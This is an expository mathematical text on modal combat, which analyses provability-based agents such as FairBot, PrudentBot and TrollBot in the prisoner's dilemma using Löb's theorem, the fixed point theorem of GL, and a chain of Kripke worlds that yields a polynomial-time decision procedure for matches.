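A proof of p gives a proof of p ∨ q, so □p implies p. By Löb's theorem, p is then provable whatever q is. Duclaux and colleagues use this argument to show that DIMCID defects against every program if DIMCID's length limit is large enough. Against CooperateBot, q is false, so the equation is again p ↔ □p. The stipulated cooperation fails for the same reason that mutual defection between FairBots does.

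### From two agents to one closed formula

Theorem 4.7 of Barasz and colleagues applies these results to a match. Let X and Y be modal agents with formulas φ and χ, and let X₁, X₂, … and Y₁, Y₂, … be their third parties. Then PA proves

X(Y) ↔ φ(Y(X), Y(X₁), Y(X₂), …)

Y(X) ↔ χ(X(Y), X(Y₁), X(Y₂), …).

The theorem provides a closed formula that PA proves equivalent to X(Y), in four steps.

1. **Settle the matches with third parties.** The sentence Y(X₁) belongs to the match between Y and X₁. X₁ has lower rank than X, so the ranks in this match have a smaller sum than those of X and Y. The same holds for every other match with a third party. One can therefore start with the matches of lowest total rank and work upwards, and by the time one reaches X and Y, each of these sentences has a closed formula to replace it.
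2. **Substitute Y's formula into X's.** This replaces Y(X) and leaves an equation in which X(Y) is the only unknown. X(Y) occurs only inside boxes, because φ puts all its variables there.
3. **Solve the equation in GL.** The fixed point theorem gives a closed formula ψ that satisfies it. By soundness, PA proves that ψ satisfies it too.
4. **Identify the solution with the agent's move.** X(Y) and ψ both satisfy the equation, so by uniqueness PA proves X(Y) ↔ ψ.

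In steps 1 and 2 one replaces sentences inside boxes, which is legitimate because PA proves that the old and new sentences are equivalent.

For FairBot against PrudentBot, step 1 concerns FairBot against DefectBot. DB(FB) is ⊥, so FB(DB) is □⊥. PrudentBot's test of how FairBot treats DefectBot, □(¬□⊥ → ¬FB(DB)), then becomes □(¬□⊥ → ¬□⊥), which is always true. What remains is

PB(FB) ↔ □FB(PB)

FB(PB) ↔ □PB(FB).

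Substituting the upper line into the lower one gives FB(PB) ↔ □□FB(PB). The match comes down to the single equation p ↔ □□p.

Since ψ is closed, it has no variables and is either true or false. It depends only on the agents' formulas, so all implementations of X and Y play the match in the same way. If two separately written agents have the same formula, their moves satisfy the same equation, so they always make the same move against each other and neither can exploit the other.

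The argument needs only one of the two formulas to put its variables inside boxes, so step 2 would still work if X's did and Y's didn't. A comment on *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* uses this to describe an agent facing a decision problem. The agent's formulas must be boxed, but those for the surrounding world need not be, since they aren't self-referential. When two agents play each other, however, neither designer knows whether the opponent's formula will be boxed, so the definition of a modal agent requires boxes in both.

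### Solving the equation

There is also a recipe for finding ψ. Suppose all occurrences of p lie in one boxed part of the formula, so that the equation has the form

p ↔ B(□C(p)),

where C(p) is what the box contains and B is whatever surrounds the box. Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* gives the solution

p ↔ B(□C(B(⊤))).

We first replace the whole boxed part with ⊤, which gives B(⊤). We then substitute B(⊤) for p in the original formula.

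To see why this works, let x be the boxed part □C(p), and let F(x) be C(B(x)). Since p is B(x), we have x ↔ □F(x). *Proof Theory for Bimodal Provability Logics* (2026) gives h = □F(⊤) as a solution to an equation of this form. To verify this, we have to show that h and □F(h) are equivalent.

Suppose first that h is true, so PA proves F(⊤). That proof can be checked within PA, so PA also proves h. This makes h interchangeable with ⊤ in PA, so PA proves F(h).

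Suppose instead that PA proves F(h). PA also proves that if h holds, then h is provable, which makes F(h) equivalent to F(⊤). It therefore proves h → F(⊤), which is □F(⊤) → F(⊤). By Löb's theorem, PA proves F(⊤), so h is true. PA can carry out both arguments, so it proves the equivalence. Substituting h for x in B(x) gives the formula for p.

When FairBot plays itself, the equation is p ↔ □p, and both B and C leave their argument unchanged. The solution is □⊤, which is equivalent to ⊤ because PA proves ⊤. When FairBot plays PrudentBot, the equation is p ↔ □□p. Its solution is □□⊤, which is also equivalent to ⊤, and both agents cooperate.

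If p occurs in several boxed parts, one replaces one part by ⊤, solves the simpler equation that remains, and puts its solution in place of p in that part of the original. One does this for each part in turn. Take an example from Fitting:

p ↔ (□p → □¬p).

Replacing □p by ⊤ in p ↔ (□p → □¬p) leaves p ↔ □¬p, whose solution is □¬⊤, or □⊥. Replacing □¬p by ⊤ instead leaves p ↔ ⊤, whose solution is ⊤. Substituting □⊥ for p in □p and ⊤ for p in □¬p gives the solution to the original equation, □□⊥ → □⊥. Fitting's program extracts an equivalent formula from a proof in GL. Earlier writers had dismissed that method as too unwieldy in practice, but Fitting found that it works if the formulas aren't too complicated. For a match between modal agents, evaluating formulas on possible worlds is usually quicker than either method.

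### FairBot against an agent that does the opposite

Consider an agent U that cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it:

U(X) ↔ ¬□X(U).

Against FairBot this gives

U(FB) ↔ ¬□FB(U)

FB(U) ↔ □U(FB).

If players responded directly to moves, this would be the copycat against the contrarian, and there would be no consistent outcome. Here one substitutes FairBot's line into U's and, with p for U(FB), gets

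p ↔ ¬□□p.

In the recipe, B is negation and C adds a box. B(⊤) is ¬⊤, or ⊥, and the solution is ¬□□⊥.

The formula □□⊥ means that PA proves its own inconsistency. PA is sound and consistent, so it does not prove this. Therefore ¬□□⊥ is true and U cooperates.

FairBot's move is □U(FB), which is □¬□□⊥. If PA proved ¬□□⊥, it would also prove the weaker statement ¬□⊥, its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. So FairBot finds no proof that U cooperates, and it defects. U gets 0 points and FairBot gets 3.

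There is no contradiction, since both agents respond to what PA proves and not to each other's actual move.

Arbital's entry on modal combat works through the same match and makes a slip. It gives U's move as

¬[□⊥ ∨ (□□⊥ ∧ ¬□⊥)]

and calls this arithmetically false. The part in square brackets simplifies to □⊥ ∨ □□⊥, and since □⊥ implies □□⊥, it simplifies further to □□⊥. The whole formula is therefore ¬□□⊥, as above, and it is true. The entry then concludes that FairBot's move evaluates to false. That happens to be correct, but it doesn't follow from U's formula being false. If U's formula really were false, U would defect.

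When U plays itself, the equation is U(U) ↔ ¬□U(U), which is the equation for Gödel's sentence. Its solution is ¬□⊥, which is true, so both copies cooperate. They cooperate because PA can't prove that either of them does. If two players instead each did the opposite of the other's actual move, exactly one of them would have to cooperate, and nothing would determine which.

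## Replacing proofs by a chain of possible worlds

Every move in a match between modal agents is equivalent to a closed formula, such as ¬□□⊥ for U's move against FairBot. To find out whether that formula is true, we had to argue about what PA can and can't prove, and a formula with more boxes would need a longer argument. With possible worlds, we can instead fill in a short row of truth values.

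### Worlds that see other worlds

A *Kripke frame*, named after the logician Saul Kripke, is a collection of worlds together with a list of which worlds see which. The worlds can be any objects, because only the pattern of seeing matters. Every formula is true or false at each world. ⊤ is true at all of them and ⊥ at none, and the connectives work as usual within a single world. The box depends on other worlds:

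□φ is true at a world exactly if φ is true at every world it sees.

If a formula has variables, one must also choose the worlds at which each variable is true. A closed formula needs only the frame. Here is a frame with five worlds:

| World | Sees | □⊥ | □□⊥ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | nothing | true | true |
| b | nothing | true | true |
| c | a | false | true |
| d | a, b | false | true |
| e | a, b, c, d | false | false |

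Worlds a and b see no worlds, so they see none where a given formula is false. Every boxed formula, including □⊥, is therefore true at both. World c sees only a. Since ⊥ is false at a, □⊥ is false at c. But □⊥ is true at a, so □□⊥ is true at c.

At world a, □⊥ is true and ⊥ is false, so □⊥ → ⊥ is false there. This is expected, because □φ → φ is not a law of GL.

### Which frames fit GL

Some frames violate GL. Suppose a world sees only itself. Then □⊥ is false there, so □⊥ → ⊥ is true, and so is □(□⊥ → ⊥). Löb's axiom, □(□φ → φ) → □φ, therefore fails at this world when φ is ⊥.

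According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Löb's axiom is true throughout a frame, wherever the variables are true, exactly when the frame meets two conditions:

- **Transitivity.** If w sees x and x sees y, then w sees y.
- **No endless path.** There is no infinite sequence of worlds in which each sees the next. This also rules out loops, since one could go round a loop forever.

To see why transitivity is necessary, suppose that w sees x and x sees y, but w doesn't see y. Let p be false at x and y and true everywhere else. Since x sees y, □p is false at x, so □p → p is true at x. □p → p is also true at every other world that w sees, because p is true there. So □(□p → p) is true at w. But w sees x, where p is false, so □p is false at w and Löb's axiom fails there.

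Now suppose the other condition fails, so there is an endless path. Let p be false at the worlds on the path and true elsewhere. Each world on the path sees the next one, so □p is false all along the path. This makes □p → p true at every world. At the first world of the path, □(□p → p) is therefore true and □p is false, so Löb's axiom fails again.

Suppose a frame meets both conditions, and □φ is false at some world w. Then w sees a world where φ is false. If that world sees another where φ is false, we move to that one and repeat. By transitivity, w sees every world we reach. Since no path is endless, we eventually stop at a world y where φ is false but φ is true at every world y sees. At y, □φ is true and φ is false, so □φ → φ is false. Since w sees y, □(□φ → φ) is false at w, so Löb's axiom holds at w.

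GL's other axiom is true throughout any frame, and its rules preserve this property, so every theorem of GL is true throughout every frame that meets the two conditions. In 1971 Krister Segerberg, who didn't know that GL had anything to do with arithmetic, proved the converse, that GL proves every formula that is true throughout all finite frames of this kind. Dick de Jongh and Kripke found the same result independently. One can therefore show that GL doesn't prove a formula by drawing one such frame where the formula fails.

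### One chain is enough

There are infinitely many finite frames, but for closed formulas we only need to look at one simple frame. The *height* of a world is 0 if it sees nothing, and otherwise one more than the greatest height among the worlds it sees. In the five-world frame, a and b have height 0, c and d have height 1, and e has height 2. Arbital calls this number the world's rank, which is unrelated to the rank of an agent.

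In the table above, each formula has the same truth value at c and d, although d sees a world that c doesn't. In general, a closed formula has the same truth value at any two worlds of the same height, even if the worlds belong to different frames.

The proof is by induction on formulas. ⊤ and ⊥ have the same value everywhere, and if two worlds agree on φ and ψ, they also agree on ¬φ, φ ∧ ψ and other Boolean combinations. For the box, suppose that the value of φ depends only on height. A world of height n sees only worlds of lower height, and it sees at least one of *every* lower height, because it sees one of height n−1, which sees one of height n−2, and so on, and by transitivity the original world sees them all. So □φ is true at a world of height n exactly if φ is true at heights 0 to n−1, whatever else the frame contains.

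We can therefore replace all the frames with a single chain of worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, in which each world sees exactly the lower-numbered worlds. GL proves a closed formula if and only if the formula is true at every world in the chain.

On the chain, Löb's axiom expresses mathematical induction. Suppose that at each height φ is true if it is true at all lower heights. Then φ is true at height 0, where there is nothing lower to check, so it is true at height 1, and so on.

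The reduction fails for formulas with variables. In the five-world frame, let p be true at a and false at b. Then □p is true at c, which sees only a, but neither □p nor □¬p is true at d, although c and d have the same height. Since □p ∨ □¬p is false at d, GL doesn't prove it. By Solovay's theorem, we can then replace p with an arithmetical sentence so that PA doesn't prove the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this to obtain a sentence that PA can neither prove nor refute.

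Barasz and colleagues mention the reduction in a footnote, as a folk theorem that the frames for GL correspond to chains, and leave the proof to the reader. This is too strong if taken literally, because frames for GL can branch. But matches between modal agents reduce to closed formulas, and branching makes no difference to those.

### A boxed formula changes only once

Here are some closed formulas on the chain:

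| Formula | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| □⊥ | true | false | false | false | false |
| □□⊥ | true | true | false | false | false |
| □□□⊥ | true | true | true | false | false |
| □□⊥ → □⊥ | true | false | true | true | true |
| □(□□⊥ → □⊥) | true | true | false | false | false |

In the top three rows, each added box makes the formula true at one more height. □⊥ is true only at height 0, because every higher world sees at least one world, and ⊥ is false there. □□⊥ is true at a world if □⊥ is true at all lower worlds, which is the case at heights 0 and 1. In general, □^k⊥ is true exactly at heights 0 to k−1.

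Every boxed formula □φ is true at world 0, because world 0 sees no worlds. If □φ is false at world n, then φ is false at some lower world. Every world above n also sees that lower world, so □φ is false at those worlds too. Going up the chain, □φ can therefore change only once, from true to false. It becomes false just above the lowest world where φ is false. If φ is true at every world, □φ is also true at every world.

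A closed formula can change truth value more than once, as □□⊥ → □⊥ does. But every closed formula is eventually constant, because it consists of finitely many boxed formulas joined by connectives, perhaps with some ⊤s and ⊥s, and it can't change after all the boxed formulas have made their last change. If it has at most d boxes nested inside one another, it is constant from height d at the latest, because each layer of boxes can delay the last change by only one height.

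The argument about □φ does not require φ to be closed. *Modal Combat for arbitrary games* uses this to show that a modal agent's move is eventually constant on the chain, however the opponent's moves vary from height to height, and applies the result to matching pennies. For example, an imaginary opponent might cooperate with FairBot at even heights and defect at odd ones. FairBot's move is □p, where p is "the opponent cooperates with FairBot". The opponent first defects at height 1, so FairBot cooperates at heights 0 and 1 and defects at every height from 2 up, even though the opponent keeps alternating.

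### The normal form

The one-change property also lets us simplify closed formulas. If k is the lowest height at which φ is false, then □φ is true at heights 0 to k and false above, so it has the same row of values as □^(k+1)⊥. If φ is never false, □φ has the same values as ⊤. Two closed formulas with the same row of values are provably equivalent, because their biconditional is true at every height and GL therefore proves it.

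So one can start with the innermost boxes and work outwards, replacing each boxed formula with ⊤ or with some □^k⊥. This turns every closed formula into a Boolean combination of the formulas □^k⊥, that is, a formula built from them using only the usual connectives. Boolos (2010), in *On GL*, calls this normal form theorem one of the oldest results in provability logic. Solovay found that there is no comparable normal form once a formula may contain even one variable.

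To simplify □(□□⊥ → □⊥), for example, we look up the row for □□⊥ → □⊥, which is false only at height 1. The boxed formula is therefore equivalent to □□⊥. FairBot's move against U was □¬□□⊥, which is equivalent to □⊥ because ¬□□⊥ is already false at height 0.

We can also build a formula from a row of values. The formula □^(k+1)⊥ ∧ ¬□^k⊥ is true only at height k. If a row is true at finitely many heights, we join the formulas for those heights with "or". If it is false at finitely many heights, we do the same for the false heights and negate the result. A closed formula therefore contains no more information than its row, which stops changing after finitely many steps.

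### The eventual value is the outcome

So far, the rules for the chain alone determine what is "true at a height". The normal form connects truth at a height to the outcome of a match, which depends on whether X(Y) is true of the ordinary natural numbers.

If PA is sound, the axioms of the stronger theories (¬□⊥, ¬□□⊥ and so on) are all true, so □^k⊥ is false for every k ≥ 1.

Let k be the greatest number of consecutive boxes in a closed formula in normal form. At height k and above, every □^i⊥ in the formula is false, as it is in reality. The rest of the formula consists of ordinary connectives, so the formula has its real truth value at all these heights. PA proves that the original formula is equivalent to its normal form, and PA is sound, so the two have the same real truth value.

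The eventual value of the formula for X(Y) is therefore X's actual move. U's move against FairBot, ¬□□⊥, is false at heights 0 and 1 and true from height 2 up, so U cooperates. FairBot's move, □⊥, is true at height 0 and false at every greater height, so FairBot defects. We obtained the same results earlier from Gödel's theorem, but here we need only two rows of truth values.

### What the lower worlds stand for

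FairBot's move against DefectBot is also □⊥, so FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at height 0. The lower worlds represent false assumptions about PA that PA can't rule out. The match has only one outcome, and cooperation at height 0 doesn't mean that FairBot has some chance of cooperating or that it cooperates at first and then switches to defection.

World 0 represents the assumption that PA is inconsistent. PA would then prove that DefectBot cooperates, and FairBot would find this proof and cooperate. DefectBot would still defect, since its move doesn't depend on any proof. At world 1, □⊥ is false and □□⊥ is true, so PA is consistent but PA+1 is not. World n represents the assumption that PA+n is the first inconsistent theory in the sequence PA, PA+1, PA+2, .... In reality, all of these theories are consistent.

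The false assumptions matter because an agent acts on proofs, and a proof in PA can't rely on PA's consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, adding □⊥ to PA as an axiom causes no contradiction, so there are mathematical structures that satisfy all of PA's axioms and in which □⊥ is true. These structures contain infinitely large numbers as well as the ordinary ones, and one of the infinitely large numbers meets PA's definition of a code for a proof of ⊥. Anything PA proves must be true in these structures as well as of the ordinary numbers. The ordinary numbers don't correspond to any world in the chain, because every world makes some □^k⊥ true, but at all sufficiently high worlds a given formula has the same truth value as it has for the ordinary numbers.

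*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, a tutorial on proving cooperation with these methods, suggests a more intuitive picture, in which one world is reality, the next is you imagining your opponent, and the next is you imagining your opponent imagining you. This helps keep track of nested boxes, since every box takes us from a world to the worlds it sees. It is less helpful for understanding what happens at those worlds. Someone imagining FairBot playing DefectBot would expect FairBot to defect, but at height 0, and only there, it cooperates. This is why we need to assume consistency to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. The tutorial's author later reported being surprised by this.

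World 0 also explains why PA can't prove of any sentence that it lacks a proof. Every boxed formula is true at world 0, so ¬□φ is false there. All higher worlds see world 0, so □¬□φ is false at all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Provability Logic* make the same point about frames in general, where □¬□φ can be true only at worlds that see no worlds.

### Which theory proves the outcome

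The lower part of a row is also useful, because it shows how strong a theory one needs to prove the outcome:

PA proves a closed formula exactly when it is true at every height.

One direction follows from what we already have. If a closed formula is true at every height, GL proves it, and PA proves everything that GL proves.

For the other direction, suppose that φ is false at some height k. We have to show that PA doesn't prove φ. Consider the formula

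φ → (¬□^k⊥ → ¬□^(k+1)⊥).

The formula is true at height k because φ is false there. At every other height, □^k⊥ and □^(k+1)⊥ have the same truth value, so the part in brackets is true. The formula is therefore true at every height, and PA proves it.

If PA also proved φ, it would prove ¬□^k⊥ → ¬□^(k+1)⊥. The formula ¬□^k⊥ is the axiom that PA+k adds to PA, and ¬□^(k+1)⊥ means that PA+k is consistent. So PA+k would prove its own consistency and, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, would be inconsistent, which is impossible if PA is sound. PA therefore doesn't prove φ. Solovay's theorem gives the same result, but its proof needs an elaborate construction to deal with variables, whereas Gödel's theorem is enough for closed formulas.

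The stronger theories follow easily. PA+n proves φ exactly when PA proves ¬□^n⊥ → φ, so this implication must be true at every height. Below height n it is true automatically, because ¬□^n⊥ is false there. From height n up, ¬□^n⊥ is true, so φ has to be true as well. Hence:

PA+n proves a closed formula exactly when it is true at every height from n up.

To find the weakest theory in the tower that proves an agent's move, we look for the height from which the move no longer changes. With C for cooperation and D for defection, four moves from earlier matches look like this:

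| Move | Formula | 0 | 1 | 2 and above | Weakest theory that proves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against itself | ⊤ | C | C | C | PA |
| FairBot against DefectBot | □⊥ | C | D | D | PA+1 |
| FairBot against U | □⊥ | C | D | D | PA+1 |
| U against FairBot | ¬□□⊥ | D | D | C | PA+2 |

PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against U, but it can neither prove nor refute that U cooperates with FairBot, because U's move changes between heights 1 and 2. PA+2 decides both moves.

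The same rule explains PrudentBot's second test, which requires a proof in PA+1 that the opponent defects against DefectBot. On the chain, the opponent must defect against DefectBot at every height from 1 up, as FairBot does. If PrudentBot looked for the proof in PA instead, the opponent would also have to defect at height 0. FairBot and PrudentBot itself would then fail the test, because both cooperate whenever they find certain proofs, and at height 0 every such proof exists.

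For every match between modal agents, some theory PA+n settles the outcome, because every closed formula is eventually constant. This is not true of all agents definable in arithmetic. Barasz and colleagues point out that X(Y) could be the statement that PA+ω is consistent, where PA+ω has the axioms of all the theories PA+n together. No PA+n can prove or refute this statement. It isn't equivalent to any closed formula of GL, so it has no row of values on the chain.

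## The algorithm, run on four standard agents

An agent's actual move is the value at which its row on the chain settles. In the earlier examples, we solved the match's equations first and then read each row off a closed formula. We can skip solving the equations and fill in the rows directly from the agents' definitions, from height 0 upwards.

### Filling in rows from the definitions

FairBot's match with PrudentBot came down to these four lines:

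FB(PB) ↔ □PB(FB)

PB(FB) ↔ □FB(PB) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬FB(DB))

FB(DB) ↔ □DB(FB)

DB(FB) ↔ ⊥

Each line is a rule for calculating a move at a given height. Its right-hand side consists of boxed formulas joined by connectives (or just ⊤ or ⊥), and the value of a boxed formula at height n depends only on its contents at heights below n. So once we know the moves at heights 0 to n−1, the lines determine every move at height n. Height 0 requires no earlier moves, because every boxed formula is true there. Without boxes, the lines for two copycats would not determine their moves, since each one's move at height 0 would depend on the other's move at height 0.

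The resulting rows are also the right ones. PA proves each of the four lines, and it proves that each move is equivalent to some closed formula. PA therefore still proves the lines when those formulas replace the moves, so the lines are true at every height and the formulas' rows obey them. Only one set of rows can obey the lines, because they leave no choice at any height, so the rows we fill in are the rows of the closed formulas.

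### The procedure

```
Input: the definitions of X and Y

Make the list
    put X(Y) and Y(X) on the list
    for each move A(B) on the list:
        write out A's formula with B as the opponent
        add every move in it that is not yet on the list
    collect all boxed formulas, including boxes inside boxes

Fill in the heights
    mark every boxed formula true
    n = 0
    repeat:
        work out every move on the list from the marks (height n)
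        find the boxes marked true whose contents are false at height n
        if there are none, return X(Y) and Y(X) as they stand at height n
        mark those boxes false
        n = n + 1
```

The list is always finite because an agent's formula mentions only its opponent's moves, either against the agent itself or against its third parties. Every match on the list therefore has one player from X's side (X and the agents its definition refers to, directly or through other agents) and one from Y's side. With r agents on X's side and s on Y's, the list has at most 2rs moves. FairBot has no third parties and PrudentBot has only DefectBot, so their list has at most 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 moves, which are the four above.

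Here is the whole calculation for that match:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| □⊥ | true | false | false |
| □DB(FB) | true | false | false |
| □PB(FB) | true | true | true |
| □FB(PB) | true | true | true |
| □(¬□⊥ → ¬FB(DB)) | true | true | true |
| DB(FB) | D | D | D |
| FB(DB) | C | D | D |
| FB(PB) | C | C | C |
| PB(FB) | C | C | C |

At height 0 all five boxes are true, so every agent except DefectBot cooperates. The contents of □⊥ and □DB(FB) are false there, so both boxes become false at height 1. The contents of the long box are true at height 0 because they are an implication whose condition, ¬□⊥, is false. At height 1 that condition is true, and the contents stay true because FairBot now defects against DefectBot. No box marked true has false contents at height 1, so the procedure returns mutual cooperation. The table includes height 2 only to show that nothing changes.

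### Why one unchanged step is enough

Suppose each boxed formula has the same value at height n+1 as at height n. These values determine the moves and the contents of every box, so those are also the same at both heights.

If a box is true at height n+1, its contents are true at every height up to n. The contents have the same value at n+1 as at n, so they are true at n+1 as well, and the box is still true at n+2. A box that is false at n+1 stays false, since boxed formulas never change from false back to true. All boxes therefore have the same values at n+2 as at n+1, and the same argument applies to every later height.

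This also limits the number of steps, because each boxed formula changes at most once and the procedure continues only if at least one changes. With b distinct boxed formulas, it must stop by height b. FairBot against DefectBot has one boxed formula and stops at height 1, so the limit can't be lowered in general. FairBot against PrudentBot has five boxed formulas but also stops at height 1.

It isn't enough to watch the moves, as PrudentBot against CooperateBot shows. CooperateBot's moves are always ⊤, and PrudentBot's line is

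PB(CB) ↔ □CB(PB) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬CB(DB)).

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □⊥ | true | false | false | false |
| □CB(PB) | true | true | true | true |
| □(¬□⊥ → ¬CB(DB)) | true | true | false | false |
| PB(CB) | C | C | D | D |

All the moves are the same at heights 0 and 1, but a program that stopped there would wrongly report that PrudentBot cooperates with CooperateBot. A program that checked only the outermost boxes for changes would make the same mistake, because neither of them changes between these heights. The only sign that the calculation is unfinished is the □⊥ inside PrudentBot's second test, which becomes false at height 1. This makes the contents of that test false at height 1, so the test fails from height 2.

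The procedure needs only a finite list of moves and formulas in which every move is inside a box. It doesn't use an agent's rank, so it can handle an agent whose condition mentions its own move without first rewriting the condition. Slepnev's program of 2010 cooperates if PA proves that both players make the same move. With P for its move against DefectBot, the line is P ↔ □(P ↔ ⊥). The box is true at height 0, so the program cooperates there. Since DefectBot defects, P ↔ ⊥ is false at height 0, and the program defects from height 1 on. FairBot has the same row against DefectBot because the two agents are equivalent.

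### All pairs of the four agents

Four agents make sixteen moves against one another and against copies of themselves. CooperateBot and DefectBot account for eight of these, and their moves are the same at every height. The procedure gives these rows for the other eight:

| Move | 0 | 1 | 2 and above | Formula | Weakest theory that proves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against CooperateBot | C | C | C | ⊤ | PA |
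| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | □⊥ | PA+1 |
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C | ⊤ | PA |
| FairBot against PrudentBot | C | C | C | ⊤ | PA |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | □□⊥ | PA+2 |
| PrudentBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | □⊥ | PA+1 |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C | ⊤ | PA |
| PrudentBot against PrudentBot | C | C | C | ⊤ | PA |

LaVictoire and colleagues reached the same results by separate arguments. They prove in PA that FairBot cooperates with itself, and in PA+1 that FairBot and PrudentBot each defect against DefectBot. They state that PA+2 proves PrudentBot's defection against CooperateBot. The table also shows that none of these theories can be replaced by a weaker one in the tower. PA+1, for example, doesn't prove PrudentBot's defection against CooperateBot, because PrudentBot still cooperates at height 1. In a footnote they say that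 for any two of their agents, some PA+n decides what both do. They don't give n, but PA+2 decides every match between these four agents.

PA alone proves that PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot, although PrudentBot's second test involves PA+1. The test succeeds, and PA can confirm this by checking the proof, even though the proof is in a stronger theory. Against CooperateBot the second test fails, because PA+1 does not prove that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot. Proving that the test fails requires assuming that PA+1 is consistent, since an inconsistent theory proves every statement. PA+2 adds this assumption as an axiom.

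With Howard's payoffs, each agent scores as follows against the four opponents:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot in every column, and better against CooperateBot. But the procedure quickly finds an opponent outside the table against which PrudentBot scores less than FairBot. Arbital's statement that PrudentBot dominates FairBot is therefore false in the usual sense of "dominates", which requires never scoring less against any opponent.

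Take the two-box variant of FairBot, E(X) ↔ □□X(E), against which PrudentBot defects. FairBot and E cooperate with each other at every height, because all their boxes start out true and nothing ever makes one false. Each gets 2 points. PrudentBot's match with E takes longer:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E against DefectBot | C | C | D | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against E | C | C | D | D | D | D |
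| E against PrudentBot | C | C | C | C | D | D |

E's move against DefectBot is □□⊥, so E cooperates with DefectBot at height 1. PA+1 therefore can't prove that E defects against DefectBot, and PrudentBot's second test fails from height 2. E's formula has two boxes around PrudentBot's move, so E starts defecting two heights later, at height 4. Both players end up with 1 point, which is less than FairBot gets from E. Here too, all the moves stay the same for one step, from height 2 to height 3, before E's move changes.

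### TrollBot

TrollBot cooperates with opponents if PA proves that they cooperate with DefectBot:

TB(X) ↔ □X(DB).

Arbital uses TrollBot to show that no unexploitable agent can win the cooperation of every opponent that sometimes cooperates. TrollBot cooperates with CooperateBot, but by the soundness of PA it defects against anyone who defects against DefectBot. The entry leaves TrollBot's match with itself as an exercise. The list has three moves:

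TB(TB) ↔ □TB(DB)

TB(DB) ↔ □DB(DB)

DB(DB) ↔ ⊥

| | 0 | 1 | 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| DefectBot against itself | D | D | D |
| TrollBot against DefectBot | C | D | D |
| TrollBot against itself | C | C | D |

TrollBot defects against itself, and PA+2 is the weakest theory in the tower that proves it. Unlike FairBot's match with itself, this match has no loop. TrollBot's move against itself depends on its move against DefectBot, which depends on DefectBot's move against itself. DefectBot defects against itself, and at each successive height one more move in this chain becomes a defection.

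The chain of dependencies is longer when FairBot plays TrollBot. FairBot's move depends on TrollBot's move against FairBot, which depends on FairBot's move against DefectBot, which depends on DefectBot's move against FairBot. FairBot's move is □□□⊥, so it cooperates up to height 2 and defects from height 3. Proving this defection therefore requires PA+3, even though neither agent's definition has nested boxes.

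### What a match costs

Let L be the total length of the formulas on the list, and let b be the number of boxed formulas, which is smaller than L. Working out all the moves and the contents of all the boxes at one height takes a number of steps roughly proportional to L. The algorithm does this for at most b+1 heights, so a match takes at most about L² steps, which is manageable for agents with long definitions and many third parties.

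The estimate assumes that we write out every box. An agent that looks for proofs in PA+n has n nested boxes in its formula, so the chain may have to grow with n. If n is one million, the rule fits in a short sentence, but the calculation may need about a million heights.

Deciding whether GL proves an arbitrary formula is much harder. This problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the input. All known methods for such problems take exponential time in the worst case. Pakhomov (2013), in *On the complexity of the closed fragment of Japaridze's provability logic*, traces the result to Richard Ladner's work on other modal logics. Ladner didn't mention GL, but his proof carries over easily.

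The problem remains PSPACE-complete even for formulas with a single variable, as Chagrov and Rybakov showed in *How Many Variables Does One Need to Prove PSPACE-hardness of Modal Logics* (2002) and Vítězslav Švejdar showed in 2003. For closed formulas, which have no variables, the problem can be solved in polynomial time because they need only the chain, whereas even one variable requires considering branching frames and many ways of assigning truth values.

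We begin a match without knowing the moves, but the equations determine each move at each height, so we never have to try out different values. *A primer on provability logic* calls PSPACE-completeness bad news on its face, but notes that the program for modal agents was fast enough in practice and suggests that the formulas of interest may simply be short. Short formulas do help, but the better explanation is that deciding a match doesn't require solving the general PSPACE-complete problem.

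Removing variables does not always make a provability logic easy to decide. Pakhomov studied GLP, an extension of GL with infinitely many boxes for stronger and stronger kinds of provability. Deciding variable-free GLP formulas is PSPACE-complete when all the boxes are allowed, but polynomial time is enough when only a fixed number are. The polynomial-time algorithm represents each formula by the set of worlds where it is true, and works from the innermost parts of the formula outwards. With only one kind of box, as in GL, the worlds form the chain 0, 1, 2, ..., and the method amounts to calculating rows.

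PrudentBot stays within this easy case although it uses two theories, because its formula expresses provability in PA+1 with GL's single box.

### Programs that do the calculation

Barasz and Herreshoff wrote their workshop program in Haskell. LaVictoire and colleagues describe it as efficient and give its address on MIRI's GitHub page. The researchers used it to check the examples in their paper, and in February 2015 members of the group extended it to single-agent decision problems.

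Jaime Sevilla, then an undergraduate in Madrid, wrote a second program, broader in purpose than the Haskell one, at Wolfram's summer school in 2016. Wolfram's *Jaime Sevilla*, an alumni profile, lists a theorem prover for GL, a tool that draws formulas on the chain, and a fixed-point finder. The program also rewrites closed formulas in normal form. An application called Modal Kombat combines these parts to play the prisoner's dilemma between two agents. Sevilla later called the program hugely inefficient and recommended it only for computing a few matches or for learning the subject. The Wolfram Language also requires a licence.

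A wrong stopping rule in an ordinary program would be hard to notice, because the program would still give the right answer in many matches. A proof assistant can guard against such mistakes, because it accepts a theorem only after checking every step of its proof. *Mechanising Gödel-Löb provability logic in HOL Light* (2022) describes a decision procedure for GL inside the proof assistant HOL Light. The procedure searches for a proof of a given formula. If it finds one, HOL Light produces a theorem stating that GL proves the formula. Otherwise the procedure prints the information needed to construct a frame where the formula fails.

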